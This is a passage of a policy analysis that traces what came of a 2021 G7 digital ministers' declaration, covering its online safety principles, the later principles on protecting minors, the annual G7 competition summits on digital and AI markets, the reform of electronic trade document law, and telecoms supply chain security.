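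This is a fair reply, and it shows that the search for commonalities can get governments to agree on a text even about surveillance, but not that they changed what they do. According to Inside Privacy's *OECD and the EU Adopt Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data*, the OECD countries drew the principles from existing laws, and each applies them through its own legal system. Progress within the G7 has also been slow. In 2022 the ministers wanted to build on "commonalities, complementarities and elements of convergence" to foster "future interoperability". In June 2026 the data protection authorities were working towards "even more" of the same three things, and the G7 had still not achieved interoperability.

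### What Annex 3 asks of governments and companies

Annex 3 contains eight principles. Four "underpinning" principles cover human rights, consultation, corporate responsibility and transparency, and four "operational" principles cover safety technology, children, media literacy and young people's participation. The principles' verbs, which the G7 printed in capitals, are a good guide to who has to act.

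Governments "COMMIT" only twice, once to promoting and protecting human rights online, including free expression and privacy, and once to sharing research and good practice on safety technology, meaning tools that help detect or prevent online harm. They also promise to "CONTINUE" consulting companies, researchers and the groups most affected by online abuse. They accept a responsibility to empower young people to take part in discussions about safety.

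Three principles apply only to companies, and each begins "We BELIEVE". Under these principles, companies should have systems to reduce illegal and harmful content, be open about known harmful activity and accountable for their decisions, and give priority to protecting children. No company signed the annex, so companies that ignored these principles were not breaking a promise. The media literacy principle is even vaguer, because the task is shared among governments, companies, academics and civil society.

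DCMS claimed that the principles were based on the Online Harms White Paper, the plan behind Britain's coming law on social media companies. This is plausible for the passages on companies' systems and on children. But Annex 3 does not cite the White Paper or provide for a regulator or penalties. The other members accepted some of Britain's aims without committing to a similar law.

### Harmful but legal content

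The ministers repeatedly referred to "illegal and harmful" content without defining "harmful". Child abuse imagery is illegal in every G7 country, but posts that encourage extreme dieting are usually legal, as are many false claims about vaccines, though both can do serious damage. A company that removes such posts restricts lawful speech, which the governments had committed to protect in their first principle.

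Removing harmful content can arguably serve free expression. The ministers said in the G7 declaration that such content makes people participate less online, and someone driven off a platform by abuse has also lost a way of speaking. This argument is persuasive for harassment aimed at a particular person, but much weaker for unpopular opinions or disputed facts, where removal silences one person without obviously freeing another to speak.

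The ministers said that companies should respect human rights and follow their own terms and conditions. In practice this leaves companies to decide which legal speech is harmful. They can decide more quickly than a parliament, but if governments are pressing them to remove more, they have a reason to delete anything doubtful. People whose posts are deleted then have no law to challenge. Annex 3 has no test for when a company has removed too much.

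The problem came up again at the G7's online Safety Tech Summit on 16 November 2021. Safety Tech Network's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner gives keynote address at G7 Safety Tech Summit* reports that more than 50 speakers took part and that the opening panel discussed how to balance free expression, safety and privacy. Other sessions showcased technology for countering hate, radicalisation and disinformation, and tools for protecting children. The event is decent evidence that governments shared good practice, as they had promised. In 2022 the G7 ministers planned another discussion of safety technologies for that autumn and called on platforms to strengthen their voluntary measures.

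### The principles on minors of May 2026

On 29 May 2026 the ministers agreed seven principles for protecting minors online. The ministers did not cite Annex 3, but the principles include many of its ideas in more detail.

| Annex 3, 2021 | Principles on minors, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments protect human rights online | Kept as a limit on safety measures, but no longer a separate principle |
| Governments consult companies, researchers and affected groups | Kept, with more emphasis on cooperation by service providers |
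| Companies have systems to reduce illegal and harmful content | Kept and expanded, with risk assessments, alerts and reporting tools |
| Companies are open about known harmful activity | Changed: openness about practices and safeguards |
| Governments share research on safety technology | Partly kept, as a plan for common research priorities |
| Companies give priority to protecting children | Kept, and now the subject of the whole text |
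| People of all ages learn to use the internet safely | Kept for minors and the adults around them, with AI literacy added |
| Young people help to shape discussions | Weaker: policymakers should listen to minors |

The first new principle covers age assurance, which means checking or estimating a user's age. The G7 ministers wanted it to keep minors away from products that are illegal for them, such as pornography and alcohol, and to limit their exposure to other risky services. This avoids part of the 2021 problem, since a service can keep legal material available to adults without showing it to children. But adults may have to prove their age to read something lawful. The ministers recognised the risk to privacy and free expression, and asked for the least invasive means. The data protection authorities followed in June with their own declaration on privacy-preserving age assurance, according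 to CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026).

In 2021 the ministers mentioned "safety by design" only in general terms. Now they wanted minors' accounts to start with protective settings, for example ones that stop strangers from contacting minors or seeing where they are. They also said that recommendation systems should not maximise minors' attention.

Most of the other additions concern generative AI. The ministers said that chatbots can worsen existing risks or create new forms of them, and mentioned manipulative simulated interactions, but they did not give chatbots a separate principle. They were firmer on sexual abuse imagery, including images made with AI, and said that its creation and distribution must be prevented. For this they built on an action plan that interior ministers had agreed in September 2021, also under the British presidency, in the G7's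 *Protecting against online exploitation, violence and abuse* (2021).

Each country decides how to apply the principles, and the ministers expected "unique approaches". They set no minimum age for social media, required no particular method of checking age and created no common regulator. Several principles apply only to the extent that they fit members' existing legal obligations.

In CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*, France's digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, says the deal will leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working". National laws might force that change, but in the G7 text the ministers only call on companies to put the principles into practice.

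## The promises on competition, electronic trade documents and telecoms

The ministers promised only two meetings on competition, both in 2021. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was to convene one for the G7's competition authorities, and the other was for the officials who make competition policy. The plan for electronic trade documents was more ambitious and had a timetable. The declaration covered telecoms only briefly.

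### The competition meetings of 2021

Both meetings took place. The CMA's web page on the results, *2021 Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2021), describes a two-day summit for the heads of the authorities from the G7 and the four guest countries. The UK G7 Presidency reported that policymakers had also met. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists a set of shared policy objectives from 2021 among earlier summit documents.

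The G7 competition authorities also wrote a document that ministers had not asked for, the *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2021), in which thirteen authorities describe their work. Nine represent G7 members (two are from the United States and one is the European Commission), and four represent the guests.

They broadly agreed on why a few companies dominate digital markets. People join the social network that their friends already use, so even a better newcomer struggles to attract members. An app store with many customers attracts developers, whose apps attract more customers. A company with many users also collects a lot of data, which helps it improve its products and puts rivals without that data at a disadvantage. Together these effects can "tip" a market towards one or two firms.

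Many of the authorities were also pursuing the same companies over the same conduct. The German authority's intervention led Amazon to change its terms for sellers worldwide. The Italian authority fined Google more than €100 million for keeping a rival's electric-car charging app off Android Auto. Both the European Commission and the CMA were investigating Apple's rules for app developers. The authorities called this degree of agreement unprecedented in the history of competition law. They were likely to find some common ground because they had set out to look for it, but these cases are actual examples of it.

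They also wrote that many investigations and the remedies that followed had "not sufficiently restored competition". Under ordinary competition law, an authority usually has to investigate a company's conduct and prove that it is harmful. This can take years, and a smaller rival may go out of business in the meantime.

Some governments wanted to address this with rules that a powerful platform must follow from the start, without waiting for a case, while others were still deciding what to do.

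| | November 2021 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Had proposed the Digital Markets Act, with duties and prohibitions for "gatekeeper" platforms | Act in force |
| Germany | Could already intervene early against companies of "paramount significance" | Same powers in use |
| Japan | Had a transparency law for designated platforms | Had added a law on competition in mobile software |
| UK | Consulting on enforceable codes of conduct for the most powerful firms | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
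| US | Several bills before Congress | No equivalent federal law |

Merger rules varied too. Authorities often review a deal only if both companies have enough turnover, so a large company can buy a start-up with no sales without review. Germany had added a test based on the price of the deal, and the European Commission had stopped discouraging member states from referring smaller deals to it. The American Federal Trade Commission had studied 616 acquisitions that large technology firms had completed without such a review.

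The declaration did not cause most of the reforms in the table. The German powers took effect before the ministers met, the Commission had already proposed its Act, and Britain had already set up its Digital Markets Unit. The authorities also did not try to agree on a single model. They thought there were good reasons for countries' rules to differ, as long as the rules were compatible.

### How the summits became annual

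The authorities have done much more than the ministers asked for. They described the 2021 compendium as a "one-off exercise", but updated it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. They have met every year since 2021, in Berlin, Tokyo, Rome, Ottawa and Paris.

The French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024) traces the summits to France's 2019 presidency, when the G7 authorities wrote a "Common Understanding" on competition in the digital economy. The G7 competition authorities' 2025 compendium dates them from the CMA's meeting in 2021. Both accounts are defensible. The authorities had worked together under France, and the 2021 ministers said they were building on that work, but the list of summit documents has nothing from 2020, and the regular series began with the British meeting.

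### From app stores to AI

AI was a minor subject in 2021. The authorities were interested in algorithms that set prices or rank search results, and the US Department of Justice was offering its lawyers and economists online courses in AI and machine learning. By the Tokyo summit in November 2023, generative AI had become a separate competition issue, and the communiqué covered it.

Artificial intelligence was the main subject of the meeting in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power and data, and people who know how to use them. Suppose a start-up rents computing power from a cloud company that also sells a competing model and owns a stake in the start-up. The cloud company could raise the price, favour its own model or influence the start-up's decisions. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, participants discussed concentrated control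 of such inputs, partnerships between large technology companies and smaller innovators, and dominant firms that operate at several stages of the supply chain. They also discussed copyright, consumer protection and personal data.

The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the communiqué's warning that high costs, economies of scale and proprietary data may "make entry difficult and may reward first movers". The authorities and policymakers also agreed guiding principles for AI markets. Another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, explains the first principle, fair competition, in terms of access to key inputs and no collusion in its *Competition guiding principles*.

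The AI market does not seem to have tipped towards a single dominant company yet, though the concern is plausible. The OECD found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on, had kept improving while prices fell, and that the technological lead had changed repeatedly. It still expected the risks from concentrated computing power, data and skills to intensify. Models can therefore compete intensely even when the companies that supply all of them face much less competition.

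The main subject of the Ottawa summit in October 2025 was algorithmic pricing, in which software sets prices automatically, often by reacting to what competitors charge. Some cases are easy to judge because the sellers have made an illegal agreement. The CMA, for example, had earlier acted against two Amazon sellers who agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to carry out the deal. Cases without an agreement are harder, because competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices but not independent decisions that lead to similar prices. If each seller's software learns that rivals will match any price cut within seconds, it may stop cutting prices, and customers then pay more even though the sellers have never spoken.

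In a middle case, competitors buy pricing advice from the same supplier. Canada's Competition Bureau was investigating whether Kalibrate, which gives petrol stations pricing guidance and information about their competitors, was harming competition. Italy's authority was studying pricing algorithms in the airline industry.

The hosts' list of delegations at the Ottawa summit does not include the United States, possibly because a shutdown of the American federal government began on the summit's first day. Both American authorities contributed to that year's compendium, so they had not left the project.

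France hosted the next summit in Paris on 4 December 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, the G7 digital ministers had said the summit would examine competition in computing power, data, energy and talent. The meeting is too recent to have affected any investigation.

None of these texts requires an authority to open a case, block a merger or publish a study, and each authority must still prove its cases under its own law. The compendia list plenty of enforcement cases, but many began before the summits, and the authorities do not attribute any to the summits. After the Ottawa meeting, Benoît Cœuré, the French authority's president, praised the mutual trust among the members. That trust may well be the main benefit, although Cœuré was about to host the next summit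 and had reason to speak well of the group.

### Why a bill of lading is hard to digitise

Suppose an exporter in Brazil ships coffee to a buyer in Hamburg. The shipping line issues a bill of lading, a document that describes the cargo and promises to deliver it to the holder. The exporter sends the bill to a bank, which releases it when the buyer pays. While the ship is at sea, the buyer can resell the coffee by endorsing the bill and handing it over. In Hamburg, the shipping line gives the coffee to whoever presents the original bill.

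This works because only one person can hold a sheet of paper at a time. Anyone can copy a PDF, so two people could claim the same coffee with identical bills. A secure computer system can prevent this by ensuring that only one person controls the record. But the law may still require possession, and in English law a person could possess only physical things, so the system's user did not legally hold a bill of lading, however good the system was.

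Some companies got around this by joining private platforms whose members agreed by contract to treat an electronic record like a paper bill. But the contract bound only members, so if the buyer wanted to sell the coffee to someone outside the platform, the parties usually had to go back to paper.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law offered a solution in its 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. Under the model law, exclusive control of an electronic record counts as possession. A reliable method must identify the authoritative record, show who controls it and detect unauthorised changes. When the controller transfers the record, the recipient gets the same rights as someone who receives the paper version. The model law does not require blockchain or any other particular technology. It is a template and has no legal effect until a country passes its own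 law.

In 2021 DCMS cited two estimates to show how much electronic trade documents mattered. The International Chamber of Commerce estimated that 99 per cent of trade transactions still relied on paper, and that container shipping alone generated 25 billion documents a year. The Digital Container Shipping Association estimated that the industry could save $4 billion a year by 2030 if half of container shipping transactions went digital. Both organisations promote digital trade, and the projected saving depends on companies switching, so the estimates are best read as rough indications of scale.

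### What happened to the Annex 4 timetable

In Annex 4, the G7 ministers gave each government until October 2021 to map the barriers to electronic trade documents in its own law, consult businesses, review related regulations, identify good practice and choose a department to lead the reforms. Experts would meet that month to compare results and establish a "comprehensive framework for G7 collaboration".

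Governments carried out the studies on time, and the experts met two weeks late, which did no harm. The framework is a bigger problem, because the roadmap that followed, the UK government's *UK G7 Presidency* (2021), dated 17 December, was not binding. It set out the presidency's view of the necessary reforms, based on the discussions, rather than a plan that all the members had adopted. It had no deadlines and did not name the departments in charge.

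According to the roadmap, a few of the G7 members and guests had already changed their laws, but their companies made little use of electronic records. Some of the laws covered only certain documents or certain parts of a country. Legal reform was therefore necessary but not enough, so the presidency also wanted governments to publish clear guidance and get customs authorities to accept electronic documents where possible.

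It identified several legal problems. Countries that had signed the conventions of 1930 and 1931, which set common rules for bills of exchange, promissory notes and cheques, needed to check whether those rules prevented digitisation. France, Germany, Italy and Japan are among the parties. Governments also had to consider whether banks could count electronic records as collateral, and whether records on a blockchain would comply with data protection law. One likely difficulty is that people can sometimes demand the deletion of their personal data, but blockchain entries are very hard to delete.

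### Which G7 countries changed their law

In May 2022, under Germany's presidency, the digital ministers continued this work by agreeing principles for national laws on electronic transferable records. The principles were no more binding than Annex 4.

The UK passed its Electronic Trade Documents Act in July 2023, and it came into force that September. The Act lets a person possess an electronic trade document and gives the document the same legal effect as its paper equivalent. To qualify, a document must be on a reliable system that prevents more than one person (or group acting jointly) from controlling it at once, and a transfer must end the previous holder's control. The Act covers documents such as bills of lading, bills of exchange, promissory notes and warehouse receipts. It also matters to traders outside the UK, because many of them choose English law for their contracts.

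France followed in June 2024 with provisions on electronic transferable documents in a wider law on business finance. Canada, Italy and Japan had not passed equivalent laws by then. Germany's commercial code had allowed electronic bills of lading in principle since 2013, and American states had begun to recognise electronic documents of title well before 2021, so neither change resulted from the declaration.

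The declaration did little to bring about the British Act either. When the ministers met, the government had already asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, to recommend reforms, and DCMS expected a consultation paper shortly. Britain was mainly using the declaration to promote abroad a reform it already planned. DCMS explained that Britain had taken the subject to the G7 because trade documents cross borders, so a British reform would be much less useful if foreign courts and companies did not accept the results.

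The G7 is more likely to have influenced French law, since France agreed in 2021 to promote laws recognising electronic trade documents and supported the work again in 2022. But the UN model law had been available since 2017, and French banks and shipping companies had their own reasons to want reform. The G7 probably had the modest effect of making reform easier to justify, which is useful when a document needs legal recognition at both ends of a voyage.

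### Telecoms supply chains

According to DCMS, the G7 discussed the security and resilience of critical digital infrastructure, particularly telecoms networks, for the first time at the ministers' meeting. Very few companies make the main equipment for 5G mobile networks. If a government excludes one of them as a security risk, operators become more dependent on the others, and a fault or shortage at one supplier can then affect several countries.

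The ministers referred to two existing sets of guidance. The Prague Proposals came out of a conference of more than 30 countries in May 2019 and recommended, among other things, that governments consider how much influence a foreign state might have over a supplier. The EU's more detailed 5G toolbox of January 2020 advised member states to assess suppliers' risk profiles, restrict high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network and avoid depending on a single supplier. Neither document required governments to exclude a particular company.

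This was probably as far as the G7 could go together, because a joint ban on Huawei's equipment was not realistic in April 2021. Britain had already decided to remove the company's equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, but Germany did not reach an agreement with its operators until 2024. Under that agreement, the operators would remove Huawei's and ZTE's components from their core networks by the end of 2026.

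The ministers promised to appoint telecoms contact points and to have officials continue the discussion later in the year. The UK G7 Presidency reported that members and partners had met to share information on their approaches to telecoms security, and it recommended that they continue. It did not mention any telecoms contacts. Governments may have appointed them without announcing it, but there seems to be no public evidence of this.

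Later presidencies took up the wider subject. At Takasaki in 2023, the digital ministers agreed an action plan on secure and resilient digital infrastructure. In May 2026 the G7 ministers noted that a separate Cyber Working Group was looking at telecoms, AI and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers) that year. The contact groups whose work they welcomed did not include one on telecoms.
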